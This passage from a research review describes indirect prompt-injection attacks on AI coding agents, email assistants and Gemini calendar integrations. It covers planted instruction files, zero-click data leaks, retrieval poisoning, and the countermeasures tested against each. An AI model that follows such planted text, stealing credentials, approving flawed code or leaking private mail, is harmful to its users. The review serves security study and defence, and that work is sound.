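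The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, and ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times. Almost all the settings came from the vendors' published examples, but for Gemini they chose a trigger that gives workflows access to the project's secrets even when a pull request comes from an outsider's fork. Google documents this option with a security warning.

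The table shows how many of the attacks on each vendor's agent succeeded. An attack counts as successful if it worked on at least one of the models tested.

| Aim of the attack | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 10 |
| Make a review miss a security flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tested | 5 of 6 |
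| Reveal private repositories | 0 of 1 | Not tested | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's bill | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |

The total of 15 successes in 23 attempts combines attacks of very different seriousness. Running up the owner's bill worked in all four attempts, but it cost only about $1.11 per pull request when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused. Without this attack, the total is 11 successes in 19 attempts.

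Cline failed in one other case, when it was running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A stranger's issue led Cline to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. This result is weak evidence of how Cline would behave with a stronger model.

An attack that misleads a reviewer is harder to notice than one that steals a credential. In one test, a pull request added a security component with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file that narrowed the scope of the review. Claude raised only minor points and treated the flawed code as acceptable, but it flagged the flaw when the researchers left out the instruction file. A language model judged whether each review had missed the flaw, and the researchers checked all of its reported verdicts by hand.

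### The same request in a description and in an instruction file

GitInject's most important finding is that if a pull request adds an instruction file, the harness loads it as the owner's guidance before the review begins, although no maintainer has accepted it. This happens because the workflow downloads the project as it would look after the merge. In the earlier studies of rule files, the developer had already adopted the file.

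Isbarov and colleagues gave nine models the same malicious requests through issues and through instruction files. The table also includes some attacks through issues that had no instruction-file counterpart.

| Model | Successes through a description or issue | Successes through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
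| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Each of the nine models received two requests, one to steal a credential and one to overlook a flaw, through both the instruction file and the description, which makes 18 direct comparisons. Only the instruction file worked in ten, both routes worked in four, and neither worked in four, so the description never worked alone. The paper reports ten of 14 because it leaves out Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which resisted both routes.

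The extra authority of an instruction file made a large difference in the Gemini results. The Gemini program withholds its service key from the commands it runs. None of the three Gemini models disclosed this key when the request was in the pull request's description, but the same request in an instruction file succeeded in all five runs.

The results also show that training models to distrust descriptions is not enough. Isbarov and colleagues point out that the harness controls whether the file is loaded. Once the harness presents a stranger's file as the owner's guidance, the model has no reliable way to tell that it came from someone else.

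The model still matters, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused requests that older models from the same companies followed. It's unclear why. The newest Gemini model in the study followed both requests, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. All three companies have since released newer models.

The instruction-file result doesn't seem to depend on the attacks' exact wording. The researchers had a language model rewrite two of the attacks ten times each, then tested every version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions worked in an instruction file, but none worked in a description.

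Five runs per combination are too few to estimate success rates precisely, however. Every combination on GitHub either succeeded all five times or failed all five times. At the 95 percent confidence level, five failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43 percent, and five successes with one as low as 57 percent.

A failed attack is also evidence only about that attack. Daelman almost always got a token from the Claude action when anyone could trigger it. GitInject tested Claude on issues with the same risky setting, and both attacks failed on all three Claude models. Newer models or different wording could explain the difference. Guan's success with pull request titles in 2026 is another reason not to rule out attacks through ordinary text.

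Isbarov and colleagues then tried two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, a rival of GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They again ran each attack five times by each route.

| Attack and route | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss a flaw, instruction file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Miss a flaw, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Steal a token, instruction file | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
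| Steal a token, description | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Attacks through the instruction file worked on all three sites, so the weakness isn't limited to GitHub. On Hugging Face, attacks through the description also stole a token every time. The researchers suspect that the agent there gave the description as much authority as an instruction file, but didn't examine this closely enough to be sure. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so these results don't apply to the sites' own AI products.

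### Attacks that simulated tests missed

Many tests of prompt injection use simulated tools, which return prepared answers without running anything. Simulation is cheaper and safer than a live test, but it may leave out something the attack depends on.

Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three simulated benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu). They matched 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack succeeded live in 14 of these and failed in 55.

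| Benchmark | Real successes it missed | Real failures it counted as successes | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did, but only because they predicted that every attack would fail. About 80 percent of attacks did fail, so the predictions were usually right, but they identified none of the attacks that succeeded.

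The benchmark usually missed attacks because the simulation lacked something that a real runner has. In several attacks, the model followed the planted instruction and looked for a credential that a real runner stores on its disk. The simulated machine didn't have the credential, so the benchmark recorded the attack as a failure. The benchmark also made the opposite error, recording attacks as successful when a real runner's restrictions on network access or on reading secrets would have stopped them.

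This comparison put the benchmarks at a disadvantage, because six of the ten underlying tasks relied on features found only on a real runner, and none of the three benchmarks was designed to imitate one. The miss rates therefore don't apply to simulated tests in general, and a simulator with a more realistic runner would probably do better.

Live tests can also rule out attacks that look convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested using a failed test's error messages to make the agent replace a released version of the software with unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. But when the researchers tried it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the relevant part of the workflow, so they dropped the attack from their results.

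### What the countermeasures stop, and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several countermeasures against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four of the attacks steal credentials, four make a review miss a flaw, and one increases the bill. The researchers also checked whether the agent could still complete five legitimate reviews.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still succeed | Legitimate reviews completed |
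|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't store the workflow's token on the runner | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Recommended set: token setting, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
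| Full set: recommended set plus trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

The standard step that downloads a project also leaves the workflow's token on the runner, where the agent can read it. Maintainers can prevent this with one line that sets "persist-credentials" to false. This stops three of the four credential thefts and does not affect the legitimate reviews. The theft of Gemini's service key still works because that key is stored elsewhere. The researchers recommend the setting for every project that uses the download step, with or without an AI agent.

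Restricting the agent's tools so that it can't run the commands needed for the remaining theft stops that theft, but also prevents one legitimate review that needed the same commands. The restriction doesn't help with misleading reviews, because the agent needs no special tool to overlook a flaw.

Three of the four misleading-review attacks use an instruction file in Markdown, a simple text format, so removing all Markdown files before the agent starts stops them. This also prevents the agent from checking legitimate documentation changes, which are often in Markdown. With all three measures in place, only two attacks remain: a misleading description and the inflated bill. The agent completes four of the five reviews.

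Adding a filter that accepts only trusted authors reduces successful attacks to zero and completed reviews to three. The filter alone also stops every attack and allows four reviews, one more than the full set. However, it was bound to stop these attacks because all nine came from outsiders. It would not stop a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged, whereas removing Markdown files would still help there.

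The filter could also do more harm than the loss of one review in five suggests. A project that depends on contributions from strangers would lose automated review for most of the pull requests it wanted help with.

An agent that can advise but not merge can still reveal a credential or overlook a flaw, so this restriction changes none of the attack results. It does prevent the agent from merging bad code by itself, but whether that protects the project depends on how carefully a maintainer checks the code after a favourable review.

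With only nine attacks and five reviews, each result changes the totals a lot. The researchers also used the same attacks against every countermeasure, so the table doesn't show how an attacker would adapt. Removing Markdown files is especially vulnerable to adaptive attacks because some harnesses also load instructions from other kinds of file, and vendors keep adding more. Isbarov and colleagues did not test those files, but a project that removes only Markdown would leave them in place.

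Maintainers can also require their approval before GitHub runs a workflow for an outside contributor. None of these attacks can work until a maintainer approves the run, because the agent doesn't start. After approval, the agent reads the same planted text with the same permissions, so the protection depends on the maintainer inspecting the pull request, including any instruction files it adds, and spotting the problem before the automated review.

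## What have studies of email assistants found?

Anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in their inbox. The inbox usually also holds private correspondence, and other services send password-reset links and one-time security codes there, so someone who can read it can often take over the person's other accounts. Wu and colleagues call email accounts the "root of trust for digital identity" for this reason. An email assistant reads strangers' messages alongside this sensitive mail, and many assistants can also send or delete messages.

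An email assistant with a filter like the trusted-author one on GitHub, reading only messages from trusted senders, would miss much of the mail its user wants help with.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711.

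Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat messages. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which retrieved the email when the employee asked a question it seemed relevant to. The instructions led Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and include it in the answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it sent that information to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

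The attack could expose anything Copilot had loaded for the conversation, including earlier questions and answers, retrieved documents, and messages. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the leak went through the displayed answer.

Several safeguards failed in turn. A classifier that looks for planted instructions let the email through. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed some kinds of link. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of them, a Microsoft service, could forward requests to other sites. Copilot normally names its sources, but it left out the malicious email, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything.

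Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to do anything, and the details became public in June. Ravia says that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) also lists no exploitation. Victims would have had trouble noticing the attack, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that no one was affected, but Microsoft runs the service and was in a better position to check.

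Microsoft gave the flaw its critical score of 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which is high but not critical, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system, although the theft occurred only in the researchers' demonstration. Willison says in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post about Ravia's report, that similar leaks had already turned up in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the assistant to hostile material or tightly limited what an attacker could steal, and that EchoLeak did neither.

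Ravia also proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model use private data without the user's consent. Ravia argues that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence. Willison sees no need for the term, because models have never been able to take account of where text came from.

### Similar leaks after EchoLeak

The same research team, now part of Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes all three as ways of turning an email into data theft. The data got out through an image address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another, and code that Copilot ran in the third. The code was supposed to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no outgoing connections, but it could still send data out. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three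 ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in saying this. But three new routes for data to leave Copilot suggest that closing such routes one at a time does not fix the underlying problem.

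In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find sensitive messages in the user's connected Gmail account and send their contents to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from its own servers rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own machines might not have noticed.

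### False email summaries

An attacker can also use the assistant to deceive its user. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes emails that made Copilot add a false security alert to an otherwise normal summary. The alert appeared to come from Microsoft and included a link.

Permiso tested three ways of getting a summary and got different results with the same kind of email. Outlook's "Summarize" button refused to summarise the most obvious attack. With longer and more realistic emails, it often gave a normal summary but sometimes included traces of the planted text. The Copilot chat panel in Outlook was usually more cautious, though it complied in some email programs. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, was the most likely to include the attacker's message. An employee would probably think of all three as the same assistant and have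 no reason to trust one less than another.

In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their contents into the attacker's link. Clicking the link would have sent the messages to the attacker. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack needs a click, but the link appears in a summary the user requested.

Permiso argues that people trust such a summary more than the email itself. Its researcher Andi Ahmeti said in TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* that users' learned distrust of suspicious emails "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". This is plausible, but Permiso didn't test it on users. Its report also gives no success rates, and the differences it describes between the three versions of Copilot are based on only a few examples.

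Permiso reported the flaw, CVE-2026-26133, on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within a week and finished releasing fixes on 11 March. GCVE (2026) lists no exploitation of it, but criminals have tried the general technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails meant to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

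### Malicious links are a different problem

Some attacks on Copilot have similar results but don't involve planted content. In *SearchLeak* (2026), from the data security company Varonis, the attacker sends the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link contains instructions, and clicking it submits them to Copilot's search page as though the victim had typed them. Copilot then searches the victim's mailbox and leaks what it finds. Varonis says the attack could expose security codes, password-reset links, meeting details and company files.

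SearchLeak puts the attacker's words in I_u, the user's request, instead of M_t, the retrieved content, so it is not an indirect prompt injection as this report uses the term. Marking retrieved emails as untrusted would not stop it, because the malicious request doesn't come from an email. Users can't protect themselves from EchoLeak by avoiding suspicious links, because there is no link to avoid.

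Both attacks exploited the browser's trust in a Microsoft service that could pass data on to an outside server. SearchLeak also exploited a delay in one of Copilot's safeguards. Copilot made dangerous output harmless only after it had finished writing the answer, and by then the browser had already sent the data.

Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The database gave EchoLeak the same score, but Microsoft's scores for the two flaws were almost three points apart. A later set of Copilot flaws called CoSnitch also relied on malicious links, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

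### Does the assistant retrieve the planted email?

An assistant that gets a general question has to search the mailbox, as in the harder levels of the LLMail-Inject contest, and may retrieve other emails instead of the planted one. The EchoLeak researchers wrote their email to match questions on a range of workplace topics. Ravia says this was enough for the demonstration but doesn't say how often Copilot retrieved the email.

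Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that most earlier tests skipped this step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email and making that email the malicious one. They studied a common kind of search that uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system measures the similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* as the cosine of the angle between them:

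sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It then gives the model the texts most similar to the user's question. In these tests it passed on the top five, so a planted text reached the model only if fewer than five legitimate texts matched the question better.

The researchers planted one malicious text per question in 11 standard test collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Without optimisation, the planted text never reached the top five results. They then used an automated search to find a short string of words that made the text match a particular question more closely. With this string added, the system retrieved the text almost every time in seven collections. In harder collections, a slightly longer string usually raised the rate above 80 percent. The size of the collection made no clear difference. The attack was more likely to fail when the collection already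 had several documents that closely matched the question.

The result for ordinary text offers limited reassurance because the text was a bare instruction unrelated to the questions, and an attacker would presumably write about a relevant topic. In the researchers' email tests, a simpler method without optimisation also got the message retrieved every time for three of four goals, and 56 to 63 percent of the time for the fourth.

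For these tests, Chang and colleagues used real emails from Enron, a former US energy company. They chose a user with more than 50 sent and received messages, generated ten questions the user might ask, and planted one malicious email for each. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when they combined the optimised string with the simpler method. The assistant retrieved the malicious email in at least 98 percent of these runs.

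| What the planted email aimed to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a false answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Send an email that spreads the attack further | 18% | 64% |
| Run a harmful program, with one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run a harmful program, with several agents working together | 80% | 36% |

Retrieval was nearly constant, so it can't explain the range from 2 to 98 percent. GPT-4o almost never ran the harmful program when it worked as a single agent, but usually did when several agents shared the work. The researchers suspect that the agent running the program saw only another agent's request, not the suspicious email or the user's original question. But they had to adapt the planted text for the group of agents, so the use of several agents may not account for the whole difference.

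Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might respond differently. The retrieval results depend on the embedding model instead, and the attack worked on all eight the researchers tried. With commercial embedding models, the attack cost 21 to 76 cents per question.

An attacker still has to guess roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the assistant uses. Text optimised for one small open model reached the top five only 10 percent of the time with OpenAI's model, but text optimised for OpenAI's model did so 74 percent of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that combine several kinds of search or re-rank the results, which they acknowledge could weaken the attack.

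These obstacles matter much less when a user asks what is new in the inbox, because recent emails then reach the model regardless of their content.

### How often the assistant complies

Wu and colleagues measured what happens after the assistant reads the email. Their attack made false claims about the state of the mailbox instead of openly giving the assistant an order. It could aim to obtain private data, send phishing emails, give the user false information, or clutter the mailbox.

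The researchers first ran 480 controlled trials using four popular frameworks for building agents and six models from different companies. For each attack goal and model, they tried five emails on each framework. All the mailboxes and private data were artificial. The attack succeeded in 353 trials, or 73.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval of about 69 to 77 percent). Attacks that aimed to give the user false information succeeded most often, at 79.2 percent, and those that aimed to send phishing emails succeeded least often, at 67.5 percent.

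The new attack succeeded about twice as often as the strongest alternative, the best of three automated optimisation methods, which succeeded in 33.1 percent of trials. Emails written by a language model succeeded in 14.4 or 22.5 percent, depending on the model's instructions. The new attack succeeded nine to sixteen times as often as four older attacks that use fixed templates to tell the assistant what to do, but these are a weak comparison, with success rates of only 4.6 to 8.1 percent. The optimisation methods may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers developed those emails against older open models and used them unchanged on the newer ones.

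When Wu and colleagues removed the false claim about the mailbox from their attack, its success rate fell to 23.1 percent. This supports their view that the attack succeeds mainly because of the false claim.

In 48 of the 127 failed attacks, the model doubted or ignored the email's claim, or didn't accept what the email said to do about it. It refused the action as unsafe in 16 and asked for confirmation or further permission in 12. In the remaining 51, the assistant completed only part of the attack, used a tool incorrectly, lacked a permission, hit a software error, or did something that didn't meet the definition of success. Some of these 51 attacks might have succeeded in a slightly different set-up.

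Ordinary email filters may not help much. Four popular, freely available classifiers for spam and phishing flagged only 5.0 to 9.2 percent of the attack emails. Large email providers' own filters might do better, but the attack later succeeded through all ten public email services the researchers tried, including Gmail and Outlook.

### What it means that all 63 applications failed

Wu and colleagues then tested real email applications. They found 104 candidates on GitHub and Hugging Face, and kept the 63 that they could connect to a test mailbox and get working. They ran all 63 with Gmail and each of the six models, which made 378 combinations. They also ran compatible applications with GPT-5.2 and each of the ten email services, for another 492. In all 870 cases, the attack eventually succeeded. (The 63 combinations of GPT-5.2 and Gmail appear in both sets with the same results, so there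 seem to be 807 distinct combinations.)

The researchers counted a combination as successful even if it took more than one attempt, so a result of 63 out of 63 doesn't mean that every email worked. On average, the first success took 1.84 attempts in the first set and 1.89 in the second. The first set had 378 successes, one per combination, in 696 attempts, which gives a rough success rate of 54 percent per attempt.

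The applications were tested only for the theft of private data, so the fairest comparison is with the controlled trials that also tested for it.

| Model | Controlled trials, all goals | Controlled trials, private data | Real applications, private data, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5% | 60% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 80% | 52% |
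| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 85% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.5% | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | 90% | 71% |
| All six | 73.5% | 76.7% | 54% |

Every model was harder to attack in the real applications than in the controlled trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least. But attacks on Claude in these applications took an average of 2.4 attempts to succeed, so an attacker who can send two or three emails would probably succeed even against Claude.

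The result is strong evidence that none of the 63 applications had a safeguard that reliably stopped this attack. It is weaker evidence about the other three goals, which the researchers didn't test on these applications. It also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against someone who uses the assistant only occasionally, or who notices a strange email and deletes it first.

The 63 applications came from public code and model repositories, so they don't represent all email assistants, and the results don't directly apply to those built into Outlook or Gmail. Some were more than obscure demonstrations. Fifty had both an official website or similar page and a history of published versions, and 41 had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, which show interest in a project but don't measure how many people use it.

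Wu and colleagues informed the 67 vendors behind the four frameworks and 63 applications. Twenty-two acknowledged the risk, including those behind all four frameworks, and the reports led to 16 CVE numbers. The flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out, so the researchers withheld the CVE numbers to avoid pointing attackers to vulnerable products. EchoLeak was easier to deal with because Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once.

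### Checking the mailbox's real condition

Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the frameworks checking whether a tool call had the right format and permissions, but not whether the email's claim about the mailbox was true. They built a prototype that queries the email provider over the user's authenticated connection and blocks the action if the result contradicts the email. If the claim is true, a second check tests whether the proposed action and recipient fit the user's request and make sense as a response.

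They compared the prototype with existing defences.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| General warnings to the model, or markers around the email | 71.3–72.9% |
| Warning not to rely on unverified claims about the mailbox | 60.6% |
| Detectors that look for suspicious text | 69.6–71.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, which reviews the agent's reasoning and planned action | 37.5% |
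| Progent, which limits tool calls to those the user's task needs | 26.7% |
| Check of the mailbox's real condition | 0% |

General warnings and markers made no measurable difference. Most attacks still worked even with a specific warning about false claims about the mailbox, because the model still had only the email as evidence of whether the claim was true. AlignmentCheck and Progent did better because they check what the assistant is about to do.

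The prototype stopped the attack in all 480 trials, which puts its true failure rate against these emails below about 1 percent. But the researchers designed it specifically for this kind of attack. If an email made no false claims about the mailbox, the first check would find nothing wrong, and only the second could stop the attack. For example, a stranger might pose as a colleague and ask for a document. The email provider can confirm how full the mailbox is, but not whether the user wants to share that document.

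## What can a calendar invitation make an assistant do?

By sending an invitation, a stranger can put text in both a user's inbox and their calendar, where an assistant may read it before the user accepts the meeting.

A meeting can also land on the calendar even when a filter quarantines the invitation, because email and calendars use different protocols, according to a security engineer quoted in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026). The article is about ordinary phishing. Check Point, a security company, counted a few thousand malicious invitations in April 2026 and more than 118,000 in September. Those attackers wanted people to click on links, but the same route would carry text to an assistant.

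Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* recommends switching Google Calendar to one of its stricter settings, which keep out most invitations from strangers. Nassi and colleagues suggest that people could be put off choosing the option that admits only known senders, because Google warns that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts.

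### What Gemini did in the tests

By February 2025, Nassi and colleagues had tried their attacks on Google's Gemini web and mobile applications and on the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts, so the attacks affected only their own data, devices and homes. The attacker needed an ordinary computer and the victim's email address. In most tests, the planted text was in the title of an invitation, and the user then asked about upcoming events.

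The researchers demonstrated only 11 of the paper's 14 scenarios. They argue that phishing would work because Gemini could show the user any link the attacker chose, and that a worm could spread by stealing contacts from a victim's email and sending those people the same planted text. They took the remaining scenario, disinformation, from earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

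"Invitation Is All You Need" sorts its attack scenarios into five classes. The mildest is short-term context poisoning, which changes what the assistant says during one conversation. In one test, Google Assistant read out abuse in place of the user's schedule. In another, Gemini recommended investing in a crowdfunding project and supplied the link. Long-term memory poisoning gets Gemini to store the attacker's text in its "Saved Info", the notes it keeps about a user between conversations, so the text can affect later conversations that have nothing to do with the calendar.

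In tool misuse, the same specialised agent reads the planted text and carries out the harmful action. When a user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, the calendar agent deleted one at random. The researchers also got it to add events.

In automatic agent invocation, instructions in an invitation make the assistant call a different agent. One invitation led Gemini's Google Home agent to open a window, turn on a boiler and switch on the lights in a researcher's home.

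The last class, automatic app invocation, works only on Android phones, where Gemini can open other applications. In these tests, Gemini opened the phone's browser at a website the researchers controlled. The visit revealed the user's approximate location and started a file download. Gemini also opened the video-calling program Zoom and streamed the user's camera to the attacker's meeting. In two other tests, Gemini opened web addresses containing private data. One address contained the titles of six meetings. The other contained the subject line of an email, and that test started from a planted email instead of an invitation.

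### How calendar text got past the isolation between agents

A calendar agent should not be able to open the windows in someone's home, and Google had designed Gemini to prevent this. Only the orchestrator, the central model that plans the work, can start another agent. Each agent also keeps its context private and passes on only its output.

These rules stop the calendar agent from calling the home agent directly. But the calendar agent returns a list of events with their titles, so the planted text reached the orchestrator as part of a correct answer to the user's question, and the orchestrator is allowed to start any agent.

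In the home tests, Gemini first listed the meetings as usual. The orchestrator called the home agent only after the user thanked Gemini. A user who saw the window opening then would have had little reason to suspect an invitation.

The attacker gained permissions that the calendar agent never had. Isolating agents from each other gives little protection if they all send their reports to the same model and that model can't distinguish a stranger's words from the rest of a report.

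### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rate the likelihood of an attack on six factors, each from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack.

| Factor | Reason for the usual score | Most attacks | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop is enough | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | The attacker needs roughly a computing graduate's skills | 2 | 2 |
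| Window of opportunity | The attack can happen at any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The attacker needs the victim's email address | 2 | 2 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | 3 |
| User interaction | An everyday question sets it off | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 2.17 |

For most of the attacks, the likelihood is therefore

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 1.8 up to 2.4 as "likely". Phishing is rated "likely" because the victim also has to hand over a password or card number, which reduces the last factor to 0.

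The researchers then rate each attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, and keep the highest rating. A matrix combines this impact rating with likelihood to give the risk. As impact rises through the five steps, the risk from a very likely attack goes from low to medium, high, very high and critical. If an attack is only likely, the risk is high for severe impact and very high for critical impact.

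| Class | Scenario | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech | Moderate | High |
| Short-term context poisoning | Spam | Minor | Medium |
| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing (argued) | Critical | Very high |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation (earlier work) | Negligible | Low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding events | Minor | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Critical |
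| Automatic agent invocation | Turning on the boiler | Moderate | High |
| Automatic agent invocation | Switching lights on or off | Moderate | High |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Minor | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Locating the user | Moderate | High |
| Automatic app invocation | Streaming the user's video | Critical | Critical |
| Automatic app invocation | Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very high |
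| Automatic app invocation | Stealing emails | Critical | Critical |
| Automatic app invocation | Worm (argued) | Critical | Critical |

The paper's main finding is that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. In this list, 10 of 14 do, or 71 percent. The published figure matches 11 of 15, probably because the paper's table has two rows for video streaming. Leaving out the three scenarios that the researchers didn't demonstrate gives 8 of 11, which is also 73 percent.

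### Do the scores measure real risk?

The likelihood score mostly measures how easy an attack is to attempt. None of the six factors covers how often Gemini follows the planted text, how many people have windows that an assistant can open, or how many attackers would want to open them. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work on a real product, but they don't provide a success rate to compare with those for coding and email assistants.

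Averaging also gives too little weight to requirements the attack can't succeed without. Phishing fails if the victim won't type in a password, yet this requirement lowered its average by only a third of a point. Multiplying the chances of each necessary step would come closer to a probability, but the researchers would have needed data on each step.

Since 13 of the 14 scenarios have the same likelihood score, their ranking depends on impact, and some of the impact ratings are debatable. The researchers rated opening a window a critical risk because somebody might then photograph the user at home. They rated its safety impact, which comes from the chance of burglary, as severe, and that alone would have made the risk very high. They also rated email theft critical, although the test sent out one subject line and no message text. The 73 percent also depends on which scenarios the researchers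 chose to include, so adding a few more harmless scenarios would have lowered it without making Gemini any safer.

The scores do support the paper's more modest argument. Nassi and colleagues wanted to show that attacks on commercial AI systems don't require expensive hardware, inside knowledge or a machine learning specialist. Their attacks needed only a laptop and an email address, however one interprets the averages.

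### Google's fixes and the remaining risk

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes. In a statement printed in the paper, Google says it gave the work high priority and introduced or improved several defences. It required Gemini to get the user's approval for risky operations, including those that involve devices, Workspace data (such as email and calendars) or more than one application. It also improved the detection and removal of suspicious links, and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google (2025) also describes a notice that tells users when one of these defences has stopped an attack.

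Google reran the original attacks along with many variations and reported that the defences held, but gave no figures in its statement. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them being used against Google's live products.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that safeguards could reduce every risk to medium or below. This estimate is easy to mistake for a test of Google's fixes. The researchers actually scored a set of safeguards that they proposed themselves, which includes checks on agents' inputs and outputs, user confirmation, and a comparison of what the assistant does with and without the outside content. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. The likelihood becomes

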